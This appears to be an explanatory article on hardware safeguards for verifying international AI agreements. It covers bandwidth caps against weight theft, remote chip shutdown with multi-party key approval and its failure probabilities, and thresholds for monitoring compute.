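| Bandwidth caps | Slowing the theft of weights | Whoever sets the cap can cripple a cluster | Prototypes now, under the owner's control |
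| Remote shutdown | Disabling smuggled chips | One government, or a thief with its keys, disables everyone's | After an agreement on who controls it |

Read-only monitoring can leak secrets, but it can't stop a hospital's software from working, as remote shutdown can. Even if the government that built the shutdown mechanism never misuses it, someone could steal the key.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends caution with any mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggests that several parties approve each action. Suppose that each party has a 5 per cent chance of losing its key to an attacker in a given year, and a 5 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to act when it should:

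| Approval needed from | Chance an attacker can give the order | Chance a proper order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Two out of three is by far the best compromise here, but the figures depend on the three acting independently. The United States and China would have to find a third party that neither could pressure, and they might prefer to accept more failed orders instead.

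The other safeguards also apply to monitoring. Baker and colleagues would release as little confidential information as possible, vet taps and sensors thoroughly, and restrict what those devices can do. They would also verify only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months, which would exempt universities and small companies.

That last safeguard will probably become harder to keep, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. The 2025 draft agreement sets its monitoring threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s. A limit low enough to catch the models that worry governments could bring thousands of small laboratories under inspection. Governments could instead accept a higher limit and miss some of those models, or track small clusters only through sales records, which are less intrusive than a tap but much easier to evade.
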